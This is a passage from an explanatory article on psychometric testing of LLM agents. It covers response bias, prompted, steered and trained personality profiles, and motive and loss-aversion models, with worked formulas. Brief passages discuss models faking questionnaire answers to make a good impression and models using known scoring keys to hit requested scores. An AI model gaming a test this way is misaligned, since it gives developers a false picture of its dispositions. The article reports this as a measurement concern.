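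If scoring simply gives a point to one of two traits for each pair, the total is fixed, and nobody can score high on all five traits. Such scores show which traits are strongest within a respondent but can't show whether one respondent is more extraverted than another. Okada and colleagues therefore used item response theory, which uses statistical models to estimate trait levels from the pattern of answers. Their model treats each comparison as the difference between how well the two statements fit the respondent.

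Nine LLMs then answered as 50 personas with known Big Five targets, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the researchers divided the average shift between the two conditions by the SD of the shifts across personas. The shifts were consistently large with ratings. The matched pairs made them much smaller while mostly preserving the differences between personas, although the trade-off varied by model.

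This experiment measures how easily a model can fake its answers when told to, which may differ from how favorably it describes itself unprompted. As with rewritten items, the published norms don't apply to the new format, so it is more useful to a developer checking a prompted profile than to one who needs a percentile.

### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

Response bias, unlike social desirability, doesn't depend on what an item says. Its best-known form in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites survey research that puts it at around 10 percent. A model might just as easily tend to disagree, or to choose whichever option is labeled "B".

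Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe the answer of respondent i to item j as:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

The midpoint of the scale is m, which is 3 on a 1-to-5 scale. The trait level is θ, and the response bias is b, which is positive for respondents who lean towards the high end of the scale and negative for those who lean towards the low end. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, and ε is random error. A high trait level raises answers to "I worry about things" and lowers answers to "I keep my cool", but a positive bias raises both.

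Averaging over many items removes most of the random error. The mean answer to forward-keyed items, F, should be θ + b, and the mean raw answer to reverse-keyed items, R, should be 2m − θ + b. Solving for the two unknowns gives:

trait estimate = m + (F − R) / 2

bias estimate = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose an agent averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed items before reverse-scoring. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.4 / 2 = 3.2, and its bias estimate is 8.0 / 2 − 3 = +1.0. The agent is close to neutral on the trait but agrees with almost everything.

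How much this matters depends on the test. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the ordinary scale score works out as:

scale score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

With equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the bias cancels and the agent scores 3.2. With only forward-keyed items it scores 4.2, and with only reverse-keyed items it scores 2.2. Against the first invented norm sample (mean 3.4, SD 0.6), these scores correspond to T-scores of 47 (average), 63 (high) and 30 (extremely low).

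### How 56 models compare with people

Meyer and colleagues applied this to 46 open-source and 10 proprietary models, treating each model as one respondent. For personality, they used the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the answers of 20,993 people from Johnson's archive. For risk-taking, they used 24 measures that 1,507 people had completed, ranging from questionnaires about impulsiveness to choices between lotteries. Keying also applies to choices, since a respondent who likes risk should choose the risky lottery whether it is option A or option B.

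Their main test is whether F and R rise and fall together across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, and the correlation ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise together and ρ is positive.

| Trait | ρ in 20,993 people | ρ in 56 models | ρ in the 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
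| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

The remaining five models gave the same number for all 300 items. Leaving them out weakens the correlations but doesn't change their direction.

The correlation also yields the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias. Ignoring random error, the variance of both F and R is the trait variance plus the bias variance, and their covariance is the bias variance minus the trait variance. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives ρ, and rearranging gives:

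π = bias variance / (trait variance + bias variance) = (1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, π is (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9 percent in people and (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84 percent in models. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models.

These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that 84 percent of any one model's score is bias. If all 56 assistants were equally conscientious, π would be 100 percent even if a balanced test measured each of them correctly. The models' trait estimates did cluster near the midpoint. The result therefore most undermines rankings of models by personality and scores from tests with unbalanced keying.

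Response bias can also make a test look reliable. The researchers compared the share of reverse-keyed items on 29 measures (5 for personality and 24 for risk) with the average correlation among the items after reverse-scoring. The two correlated at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' Cronbach's alpha ran from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists normally consider good or excellent. On balanced measures, the average correlation among items fell to about zero, and alpha turned negative.

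Response bias pushes all the items of a forward-keyed scale in the same direction, so they correlate. It pushes reverse-keyed items the opposite way once their scores are reversed. If bias were the only source of correlation, and items with the same keying correlated at r, the average correlation between items on a long scale would be r × (1 − 2p)², where p is the proportion of reverse-keyed items. That is r with no reverse-keyed items, 0.16r with 30 percent, and zero with half.

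Meyer and colleagues repeated the reliability analysis in ten conditions that varied whether earlier items were in view, whether answers came from generated text or token probabilities, and whether the answer options were in normal or flipped order. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Removing the reverse-keyed items that contain negations left the values of ρ almost unchanged, so trouble with words such as "not" doesn't explain the personality result either.

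Some models tended to agree with items and others to disagree, and each model's tendency was fairly stable within a questionnaire, so the bias doesn't look like ordinary agreeableness towards the user. Social desirability can't be the source either, because it raises conscientiousness scores on both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and the statistical model therefore counts it as trait. For the same reason, balancing a questionnaire doesn't correct for flattering answers or reveal when a model is using its knowledge of the scoring key to hit a requested score.

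Proprietary models showed less bias than open-source models. Their median bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the human median on openness and extraversion. Averaged over the personality and risk measures that had both kinds of items, the mean absolute bias was 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-source models, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Among open-source models, larger size alone did little to reduce bias.

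It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a particular agent. The researchers tested each model in its default state, without a persona, and at temperature 0, although they doubt that random sampling would change much. They tested only ten proprietary models, too few for separate statistical inference, and ran them in only one of the ten conditions. Half of the open-source models in the reliability analysis had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, so the figure of 81 to 90 percent may be too pessimistic for an agent that runs on a leading proprietary model. The researchers also caution against concluding that LLMs have no dispositions, since tests written for LLMs might still find some.

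### A favorable verdict from the MMPI

By contrast, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, gave LLMs the MMPI-2, a clinical inventory of 567 true-or-false statements designed for humans, and concluded that it is a valid tool for assessing their personality traits.

The MMPI-2 has validity scales that check how a respondent has used the test. The True Response Inconsistency scale uses pairs of statements where giving the same answer twice is contradictory, so it detects people who mark "true" whatever the statement. The researchers excluded Falcon-7B Instruct based on this scale because it answered "true" 96 percent of the time. The Variable Response Inconsistency scale detects contradictory answers more generally, including those of people who answer at random. Models that scored above the traditional human cut-off of 80 on this scale gave untrustworthy results. Most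 of the others had alphas of around 0.8, similar to people.

The Lie scale, which is meant to detect respondents who deny small faults that nearly everyone has, is harder to apply to AI agents because a chatbot that denies ever having been late for an appointment may be telling the truth. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports high scores for GPT-4o on the corresponding scale of a different questionnaire and interprets them as social desirability, but some of the denials behind those scores may be accurate.

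The main evidence in *MindShift* comes from personas, which combine one of 100 short character descriptions with a sentence for one of 15 scales, such as "I tend to have a passive personal attitude" for mild depression. In the large instruction-tuned Qwen-2 and Llama 3 models, strong sentences moved the score in the expected direction in 98 to 100 percent of cases, and sentences describing the opposite of the trait did so in 95 to 97 percent.

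This can be true even if Meyer and colleagues are right about response bias. They compared different models without personas, which differ a lot in bias and little in trait, while Vasiliuk and colleagues compared one model with itself under different personas. If the model's bias stays the same, subtracting one score from the other removes it and leaves only the change in trait. The results for the simulated eating-disorder patients fit this explanation. Their scores were highly repeatable within most models, but the models' default scores without a persona ranged across nearly the whole scale.

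Suppose a prompt raises the trait level of the agent with a bias of +1.0 from 3.2 to 3.8. A scale with only forward-keyed items will show a rise from 4.2 to 4.8, which is the correct change. But against the invented norms, 4.8 is a T-score of 73, while the agent's trait level corresponds to 57. A developer could therefore use the scale to check whether the prompt worked, but would be badly misled about the agent's human percentile. The measured change would be too small if the scores hit the top of the scale, and it could also be wrong if the prompt altered the bias. Neither study tested whether prompts do that.

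Vasiliuk and colleagues calculated their T-scores from the answers of 41 language models, because the averages of models and people differed too much, and they make no claim about human percentiles. Falcon's habit of answering "true" produced above-average scores on 13 of the 15 scales, which suggests that many of these scales have few items where "false" counts towards the trait. A shared tendency to say "true" can raise alpha on such scales, so the study's alphas are less reassuring than they seem. The persona sentences also resemble the items, so the results may mainly show that models follow instructions, as with any prompted trait.

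A developer can check a single agent for this kind of bias without a new test, using the raw answers and the scoring key to calculate F and R with and without the persona prompt. The two bias estimates show whether the prompt changed the trait, the answering habit or both. This calculation requires reverse-keyed items. For tests without them, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the answer options on half of the items. This might separate trait from bias without rewriting the items, but they haven't tested it.

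## Setting a personality profile in a language model

Developers have to decide what the numbers in a target profile mean before they put it into a model. If the invented agent should score 3.9 for extraversion on a test that runs from 1 to 5, its target is 72.5 percent of the way up the range, but at about the 80th percentile of the first invented norm sample. A target of "80 out of 100" could therefore mean a score of 3.9 if the number is a percentile, or 4.2 if it is a share of the range. Researchers use both scales, so their error figures are not directly comparable.

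### Trait scores in the prompt

The simplest method is to describe the profile in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Big5-Scaler, the prompting method that *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) uses as a baseline, states the five target numbers in the prompt and requires no training. Other researchers replace the numbers with graded descriptions, an approach that Serapio-García and colleagues tested in detail. For example, *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes each trait at one of nine levels, from "extremely low" to "extremely high", to create simulated social networks of 100 agents.

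In *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics*, Kruijssen and Emmons (2025) tested prompted profiles on ten agents designed to trade cryptocurrency. GPT-4o wrote a template for each agent, with a whole-number score from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait, a matching Myers-Briggs type, a communication style, goals and a backstory. The researchers put these templates into the system prompts of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini and o1. Each agent then took a 50-item Big Five test and a 70-item Myers-Briggs test, one item at a time. Kruijssen and Emmons call the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types, pseudoscientific, but included it because it is popular.

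For each Big Five trait, they compared the ten agents' scores with their targets. Two of their measures are errors:

MAE (mean absolute error) = average of |score − target|

RMSE (root mean squared error) = √(average of (score − target)²)

Both are zero for a perfect match, and RMSE gives more weight to large misses. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line when plotted against the targets, Spearman correlation measures how closely their rank orders match, and Cohen's kappa measures exact agreement beyond chance. The researchers also applied all five measures to individual answers, treating the target as the correct answer to every item. Three measures for the Myers-Briggs test, also applied to both scores and answers, brought the total to 16.

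Each model's score is its average across all 16 measures, with errors rescaled so that 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.63, GPT-4o and o3-mini both scored 0.78, and o1 scored 0.79. When the agents had to give a reason for each answer, GPT-4o-mini improved to 0.70 while GPT-4o fell to 0.72. Training GPT-4o on 130 examples of an edgier communication style changed how it wrote but left its average at 0.76.

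These averages are hard to interpret because they mix errors with correlations, and because the rescaled error (1 − error / 4) can give a poor match a fairly high score. With the published targets, an agent that ignored its template and scored 3 on every trait would have an MAE of 1.14, or 0.72 after rescaling. Its scores would not correlate with its targets, which is a good reason to report errors and correlations separately.

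GPT-4o and o1 came close to their targets on extraversion, conscientiousness and neuroticism. On openness, the agents' targets ranged from 2 to 5, but their scores only from about 3 to 5. Kruijssen and Emmons suspect that OpenAI's training and built-in instructions push the models towards curiosity.

A model could also match its target by copying. The template gives each trait as a number out of 5, and the test uses the same 1-to-5 scale, so the model could repeat that number on forward-keyed items and flip it on reverse-keyed ones. Kruijssen and Emmons argue that their agents instead reasoned from their personalities, because single answers scattered around the target and only the averages were accurate. But answers could also scatter if a model recognized the trait behind each item and adjusted the copied number to the wording. In one published example, a fine-tuned agent with an extraversion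 target of 2 gave "I am the life of the party" a 1 and explained that "extraversion isn't my currency", so it had clearly identified the trait. Han and colleagues found that models can nearly always do this.

### Steering and trained adapters

The rest of the conversation can weaken the effect of a prompted profile. Developers with access to a model's activations or weights can set the profile there instead. Cho and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on three open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. The target for every method was five numbers from 0 to 100, each marking a position on the test's range.

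For steering, they first had to find a direction in the activations for each trait. They gave the model 300 numeric personas, each with an open-ended question, and recorded the activations at the last token. The direction for extraversion is the one along which the activations vary with the extraversion score in the prompt. During a conversation, the software adds this direction to the activations in the middle half of the network's layers, multiplied by:

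strength = c × (2 × target / 100 − 1)

The constant c scales the strength. A target of 75 gives a strength of 0.5c, a target of 20 gives −0.6c, and a target of 50 gives zero, which leaves the model's default behavior unchanged. A model that describes itself as very conscientious by default will therefore still do so at a target of 50, although 50 is supposed to mean the middle of the scale.

An adapter is a small trained component that changes what the network computes while the original weights stay fixed. In PsychAdapter, a small network turns the five trait scores into one vector for each middle layer, and the software adds these vectors to the activations. This resembles steering, except that the vectors come from training on example replies. DPG instead generates a separate weight change for each profile, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA represents the change to a large table of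 weights as the product of two much narrower tables, which leaves far fewer numbers to learn.

Cho and colleagues had to rebuild the steering method, PsychAdapter and DPG because no official version supported their setup. Their results may therefore differ from what the original developers would have gotten.

### The FATE-5 encoder

Like a prompt, Cho and colleagues' own method, FATE-5, works through the model's input, but it doesn't use words. Language models convert every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. FATE-5 uses a small network called an encoder to turn the five target scores into 64 such vectors, which the software places before the ordinary prompt. These vectors don't have to correspond to words, so they can vary smoothly with the target scores.

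Training adjusts the encoder to reduce a combined loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from the desired output:

total loss = 0.6 × dialogue loss + 0.4 × survey loss

The dialogue loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to replies from speakers with the target profile. About 30,000 of the example replies come from dialogues in which a speaker was instructed to show a high or low level of one trait. Another 16,000 are Reddit comments by users with known Big Five scores.

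The survey loss is low when the model answers questionnaire items in line with the target. Since there are no human answers for every possible profile, Cho and colleagues calculate the answers by running the scoring key backwards. For an item with M answer options:

forward-keyed answer = round(1 + (M − 1) × target / 100)

reverse-keyed answer = round(M − (M − 1) × target / 100)

With an extraversion target of 75 and five answer options, the target answer for a forward-keyed item such as "Start conversations" is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4. For a reverse-keyed item such as "Don't talk a lot", it is 5 − 4 × 0.75 = 2. Under Meyer and colleagues' formulas, these answers give a trait estimate of 4 and a bias estimate of zero, so the survey loss also trains the model not to agree with everything.

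The rule gives every item for a trait the same answer, so the rounding errors don't average out over a scale. Targets of 40, 50 and 60 all produce only threes. Even a model that followed the rule perfectly on a new five-point test would have an RMSE of about 7 points on the 0-to-100 scale. The training answers are also more uniform than most people's, since someone with an average of 4 will usually mark a mixture of threes, fours and fives.

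Adding the 64 vectors made conversations less natural, so Cho and colleagues added a second training stage. They kept the encoder fixed and had the model write five candidate utterances for each of 200 random profiles. Another LLM rated how natural each utterance was and estimated the speaker's profile. The reward was:

reward = naturalness − λ × RMSE between the estimated and target profiles

With λ set to 1, an utterance with a naturalness of 75 and a profile error of 20 scores 55. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a LoRA adapter that makes the highest-scoring candidate more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

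### Results in conversation and on questionnaires

To test the profiles in conversation, Cho and colleagues gave two agents independent random profiles and had them talk for ten turns on a topic suited to one trait, such as making friends for extraversion. Three LLM judges chose the agent that showed more of that trait. Trait accuracy is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 50 percent. Even perfect control would not give 100 percent, because the two agents' random targets for a trait will sometimes be nearly equal.

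The questionnaire results come from two tests kept out of training, the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI) and the BFI-2. Monotonicity is the Pearson correlation between target and score when one trait's target moves from 0 to 100 and the others stay at 50. Recovery error is the RMSE between the target and measured profiles over 25 random profiles. An agent that always scored 50 would have an expected recovery error of 100 / √12 = 28.9, the standard deviation of targets spread evenly from 0 to 100.

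| Method | Trait accuracy in conversation (%) | Naturalness (0–100) | Monotonicity, conversational wording | Recovery error (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big5-Scaler prompt | 51.3–65.3 | 39.4–54.1 | 0.65–0.93 | 18.0–25.4 |
| Steering | 74.3–80.3 | 2.6–21.6 | 0.45–0.78 | 26.8–28.8 |
| PsychAdapter | 69.7–78.7 | 14.7–28.2 | 0.36–0.67 | 27.3–39.8 |
| DPG | 63.0–69.7 | 26.9–34.8 | 0.48–0.74 | 28.5–30.8 |
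| FATE-5 | 72.7–76.3 | 39.1–45.4 | 0.98–0.99 | 8.9–12.4 |

The ranges cover the three models. Steering made the traits easy to see but the conversations unnatural, with a naturalness score of 2.6 out of 100 on Llama-3-8B. Human raters also found that model's steered dialogues unnatural. The 59 crowd workers gave them 20 for naturalness, compared with 74 for the Big5-Scaler prompt and 68 for FATE-5. They rated only ten dialogues per method, so the smaller differences they found in trait accuracy (78.5, 73.3 and 78.7 percent) don't show which method is best.

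FATE-5 had by far the lowest recovery error, and its monotonicity was 0.97 to 0.99 across both wordings tested. But Cho and colleagues trained only FATE-5 on questionnaires, leaving the survey loss out of training for PsychAdapter and DPG. FATE-5's error is also large for anyone who needs a particular human score. It is 0.36 to 0.50 points on a 1-to-5 scale, or 6 to 8 T-score points in the first invented norm sample. If the errors follow a normal curve, an agent with a target T-score of 58 would score outside the range of 53 to 63 about half the time.

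The researchers also removed parts of FATE-5 to test their contributions. Without the survey loss, trait accuracy in free conversation fell from 75.3 to 51.3 percent on Llama-3-8B, which is close to chance. This suggests that the survey loss taught the model more than how to fill in questionnaires. Dialogue data can still be useful for setting traits, since PsychAdapter and DPG scored well above chance using nothing else. What the transfer from questionnaires to conversation implies about an agent's motives is a separate question.

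FATE-5's advantage over a good prompt was much smaller in conversation than on questionnaires. On the same model, a plain prompt that listed the five numbers, each with a short description such as "outgoing, energetic, and socially enthusiastic", reached a trait accuracy of 69.0 percent and a naturalness of 46.2. FATE-5 was 6.3 points more accurate, but with 100 dialogues per method, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points.

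Weighting the trait more heavily in the second stage (λ = 2) raised trait accuracy to 78.7 percent and lowered naturalness from 43.0 to 32.5. Oddly, rewarding naturalness alone (λ = 0) lowered naturalness to 19.4. The judge's naturalness ratings had only five levels, so candidates often tied, and the researchers got a usable training pair from only 37 of the 200 profiles.

### Why correlation is not calibration

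Suppose a developer sets an agent's extraversion to 20, 50 and 80, and it scores 60, 65 and 70. The correlation between target and score is a perfect 1.0. But the agent misses its targets by 40, 15 and 10 points, for an RMSE of 25.3. An agent that scored 50 every time would do slightly better, with an RMSE of 24.5.

Correlation ignores how steep the line is and where it starts. Here the line is:

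score = 56.7 + 0.17 × target

A calibrated agent would have an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1. The developer can correct part of the problem by using the line to find the setting that gives the desired score. For a score of 65, the developer would choose a setting of 50. But a score of 50 would require a setting of about −40, which doesn't exist. Recalibration only helps with scores the agent can reach, and GPT-4o's openness may have the same limitation.

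Bin Tareaf had planned to accept any model whose measured traits followed the targets with a rank correlation of at least 0.60. One model passed for agreeableness with a correlation of 0.96 across nine configurations, but its scores at the highest and lowest settings differed by only 0.71 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Changing the personality mix of a simulated society also had little effect on that model's behavior. He therefore added a requirement that scores at the two extremes differ by at least one point. He reports that he introduced it after seeing this case, but he applied it to every model. One point is a lenient minimum on this scale, so a model can pass and still be poorly calibrated.

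The same problem appears in Cho and colleagues' results. On Llama-3-8B, the Big5-Scaler prompt had a monotonicity of 0.93 but a recovery error of 20.7. A developer who only wants one agent to be more outgoing than another could accept that error, but it matters more than the monotonicity when an agent should match the 80th percentile of a human sample.

### Fitting in human percentiles

The error in FATE-5 is a distance on the test's score range, calculated without a human sample. The two invented norm samples show how much the meaning of that error can depend on the human norms used.

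| FATE-5 target | Score (1–5) | Percentile, first sample (mean 3.4, SD 0.6) | Percentile, second sample (mean 3.7, SD 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.0 | 25 | 8 |
| 60 | 3.4 | 50 | 27 |
| 75 | 4.0 | 84 | 73 |
| 90 | 4.6 | 98 | 96 |

An agent that hits a target of 50 exactly would be less extraverted than most people in either sample. An error of more points can also span fewer people. In the first sample, moving from 50 to 60 passes a quarter of the population, while moving from 75 to 90 passes only 14 percent.

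Meng and Chen (2026), in *PsyAgent*, set and score the profile in percentiles. The model receives five target percentiles and writes a first-person description of 120 to 200 words, without numbers or trait names. It then answers the 120-item IPIP-NEO with this description in its prompt. Leaving out the numbers makes it harder to copy the target than it was for the trading agents. The software scores the answers against norms for a 25-year-old man and reports:

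ProfileAcc = 100 − average of |measured percentile − target percentile| over the five traits

PsyAgent adds a structured biography that covers education, life experience, social background and cultural tastes. It also describes how the person behaves in eight settings, such as work, family and romance. Developers can train LoRA adapters on such material too.

PsyAgent reduced Llama-3.2-1B's average error from 49.9 to 38.2 percentile points, but Llama-3.2-3B's only fell from 28.8 to 27.8. An agent that always landed on the 50th percentile would have an average error of about 30, because Meng and Chen drew their targets evenly from 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Only three of the 20 models they tested without PsyAgent did better than this baseline. With PsyAgent, Llama-3.2-1B still did worse than the baseline, and Llama-3.2-3B beat it by about two points.

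Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Llama-3.3-70B had an average error of 36.0 without PsyAgent. Meng and Chen suggest that larger models have had more training as assistants, so they tend to hedge or describe the person instead of answering as the person. Meng and Chen didn't test this explanation directly.

The PsyAgent paper also reports cosine similarity, which compares the shape of two profiles and ignores their overall height. Without PsyAgent, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B both had a cosine of 0.84, although their average errors were 49.9 and 28.8. Cosines tend to be high here because percentiles are never negative, so any two profiles point in broadly the same direction. Even a flat profile would have an average cosine above 0.8 with these targets.

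Llama-3.2-3B's ProfileAcc fell from 72.2 to 55.7 when Meng and Chen replaced its biography with one of the same length written for a different profile. This drop doesn't show how much a good biography helps, because the mismatched one may have interfered with the target profile. Even so, a developer who edits an agent's backstory after calibration should test the profile again.

Fitting a profile in percentiles lets a developer state the target as a comparison with people, such as "more outgoing than 80 percent of young men". The comparison depends on the norm group, and Meng and Chen used the same one for every persona. Any response bias in the answers also carries over into the percentiles.

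### Checks for a fitted profile

After adjusting an agent until its scores match the target profile, a developer should freeze the settings and give the agent a test not used in the fitting. Cho and colleagues did this with the TIPI and the BFI-2, which is much better than reusing the training questionnaires. However, the BFI-2 extends the BFI, one of the two questionnaires they trained on. Newly written items would be a harder test, especially for models that have already learned the published scoring keys.

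Tests should also vary the format. On OLMo-2-13B, the monotonicity of the Big5-Scaler prompt was 0.94 when the model output a single digit and 0.65 when the items were worded conversationally. PsychAdapter's monotonicity on Llama-3-8B rose from −0.10 in the single-digit format to 0.67 in the conversational one. FATE-5 stayed at 0.97 or above in both, although its questionnaire training used only the single-digit format. The model gives a rating in both formats, so a forced-choice test or scored free text would show more about whether the profile carries over.

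A separate risk is that the profile may fade during a long conversation. Cho and colleagues' dialogues lasted ten turns, and the model saw only the six most recent utterances, so they provide little evidence about an agent that works with the same user for hours. In the *Stable Personas* experiment, self-ratings held steady up to the 18th turn while observers saw the trait fade. A developer should therefore repeat the questionnaire late in a conversation and have someone rate the agent's ordinary messages. Bin Tareaf did something similar in his simulations, using an automatic scorer to rate the traits in the agents' public posts and logging how far the ratings were from their targets.

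The last check is whether the other traits stayed the same. A prompt to be outgoing may also make an agent warmer or less careful. A developer can test for this by changing one target at a time and recording all five scores. If raising the extraversion target from 20 to 80 adds 50 points to extraversion and 15 to agreeableness, the spillover is 30 percent of the change in extraversion. Cho and colleagues varied one trait at a time but report only the score for that trait. Their recovery error covers all five traits, so it includes any spillover but doesn't show where it occurred.

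The choice of test profiles can hide spillover too. Among Kruijssen and Emmons's ten agents, the targets for conscientiousness and openness correlate at −0.81, because the template writer tended to make careless agents imaginative. If a low conscientiousness setting had also raised openness, the scores would have looked as if both traits had been set successfully. Independent random targets, like those Cho and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

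Strong wording can also change answers that have nothing to do with personality. An agent with an "extremely high" trait might give more extreme ratings to everything. Bin Tareaf therefore asked his agents about a neutral topic as well as gun control and immigration. In his main model, the spread of opinion on the neutral topic was unrelated to how extreme the political opinions were (r = −0.06). In a second model the two were strongly related, and he traced one failed replication to this tendency to give extreme ratings.

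## Fitting motives, preferences and populations to human data

Telling a language model that it is very outgoing doesn't specify how the trait should affect its choices. Other agents have named parameters for their motives and preferences, such as how quickly the need for company returns or how much a loss counts relative to a gain. Developers can fit these parameters to one person, to a human average or to the spread of scores in a whole sample. A good fit is evidence that the parameters represent the motives and preferences they are named after only if they also predict human data not used in the fitting.

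### Needs that run down and refill

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner set out his Psi theory in a 1999 book, explaining behavior by needs that an organism has to keep near a target level. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach built on this theory to create MicroPsi, a software architecture that gives an agent physiological needs such as food, social needs such as affiliation, and cognitive needs such as competence and certainty. In 2012, Bach proposed in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* that differences in these needs could produce the Big Five personality traits.

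Each need has a target value and a current value, and the gap between them creates an urge. Closing the gap gives the agent a pleasure signal and widening it gives a displeasure signal, so the agent learns which situations to seek and which to avoid. Four numbers describe each need:

- Weight: how important the need is compared with others that are equally urgent.
- Gain: how much satisfaction a success brings.
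- Loss: how large a penalty a frustration brings.
- Decay: how fast the need returns by itself.

Suppose each friendly conversation raises the satisfaction of an invented agent's need for affiliation by 0.4, and that satisfaction falls by 0.1 an hour. The agent then needs a conversation every four hours. Doubling the decay rate cuts this to two hours, but doubling the gain as well brings it back to four, so the number of conversations isn't enough to determine the gain and the decay rate.

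| High level of | Settings in Bach's model |
|---|---|
| Openness | High decay of competence and certainty, high gain from cognitive needs |
| Conscientiousness | High loss and low gain for competence and certainty |
| Extraversion | High decay of affiliation, high gain and low loss for affiliation and competence |
| Agreeableness | High decay and high loss for affiliation, low gain from competence |
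| Neuroticism | High decay and high loss for competence and certainty |

Extraverted and agreeable agents both seek company often, but they behave differently in an argument. The agreeable agent tends to give way, because winning gains it little and it would lose a lot if it were rejected. An agent set to high neuroticism repeatedly runs low on certainty, which makes it prone to episodes of anxiety.

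Bach had tried the model only in simple multi-agent simulations, and the paper contains no human data, though he was designing problem-solving tasks that people and agents could both do. He doesn't explain how an agent's settings would become questionnaire answers, so a test profile would need another step, such as having observers rate the agent's behavior.

Human data could still contradict the table. A high loss for competence and certainty raises both conscientiousness and neuroticism, so if a developer created many agents with random settings, these two traits should correlate positively. In people they usually correlate negatively. The developer could fix this by making certain settings vary together, but would need a reason other than the correlation itself.

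*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) adapts this approach to agents that talk. These agents regulate needs such as competence, affiliation and staying within legitimate bounds. Six modulators control how an agent thinks rather than what it wants. Arousal, for example, controls how quickly it acts, and resolution level controls how much detail it considers. The software calculates the modulators from the needs, so the developer doesn't set them directly. Arousal is the sum of all current urges, so raising the weight of one need makes the agent quicker to act in general. Mikeda and Goertzel describe a companion and a research assistant that share this architecture but have different need weights, goals and available actions. They present the architecture as a design and don't fit it to human data.

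Julius Kuhl's Personality Systems Interactions theory is also called PSI, but it is a different theory. *A Stochastic Model of Personality Differences Based on PSI Theory* (Hoy, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) simulates people using equations that Kuhl and Thomas Bröcker had already proposed for it. Four main parameters set how strongly a simulated person raises or lowers positive and negative feelings. The researchers exposed the simulated people to the same random series of pleasant and unpleasant events, and different parameters made different cognitive systems dominant. Following the theory, they called a simulated person conscientious if the system that detects errors was the most active. The simulation therefore shows that the equations behave as the theory predicts, but not that a person with those parameter values would score high on a conscientiousness scale.

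### Does the simulation add anything to its inputs?

A motive model can produce plausible behavior from a person's questionnaire scores, but the scores alone might predict that behavior just as well. Witten/Herdecke University's *Formal modelling and empirically-informed simulation of motive dynamics* describes a project that tested this. Psychologists there modeled each motive within a person as a small agent that acts on the surroundings and on the person's other motives, and they based the motives on empirical data. The simulation's results predicted independent measures better than its input parameters did.

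This is a harder test than reproducing the inputs, and it suggests that the rules for how motives interact contribute something. For example, a person who wants both closeness and independence may be torn between them, and a formula that only adds up motive strengths would miss that conflict.

However, the simulation has no information about a person beyond its inputs. It can only combine them more usefully, and a regression that includes the interaction between the two motives might do equally well. The project page describes the evaluation as preliminary and gives neither a sample size nor the size of the improvement.

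### Loss aversion within 20 percent

Economists often describe a habit of choice with a single number. In prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the value of an outcome x is:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

The exponents α and β control how quickly additional dollars lose their impact, and λ measures loss aversion. If both exponents are 1, a person with a λ of 2.25 accepts a coin flip with a possible loss of $100 only if the possible gain is at least $225.

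In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) tried to set loss aversion (λ) and seven other parameters in four LLMs by prompt. The prompts used profiles that describe an outlook without dictating choices, such as an investor who concentrates on protecting capital and finds losses particularly painful. A "rational" investor served as the baseline. Each model played 100 agents for each of six profiles, and Yee and Koh estimated λ from the coin flips the agents accepted.

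Their criterion for a match with people is:

error = |agent value − human value| / |human value|

An error below 20 percent counts as strong validation and one below 50 percent as moderate. If the human value is 2.25 and an agent has a λ of 1.9, the error is 0.35 / 2.25 = 16 percent, so the agent passes. It would take the coin flip for a possible gain of $190. The 20 percent limit allows any λ between 1.80 and 2.70, which is also the range of human estimates that Yee and Koh cite, so it is reasonable for loss aversion.

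The table shows their main results. The last two columns apply their formula to the values under the biased profile.

| Parameter | Rational profile | Biased profile | Human value | Yee and Koh's rating | Error | Rating by error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 | Strong | 33% | Moderate |
| Herding (following the crowd) | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Strong | 29% | Moderate |
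| Extrapolation (expecting trends to continue) | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 | Strong | 47% | Moderate |
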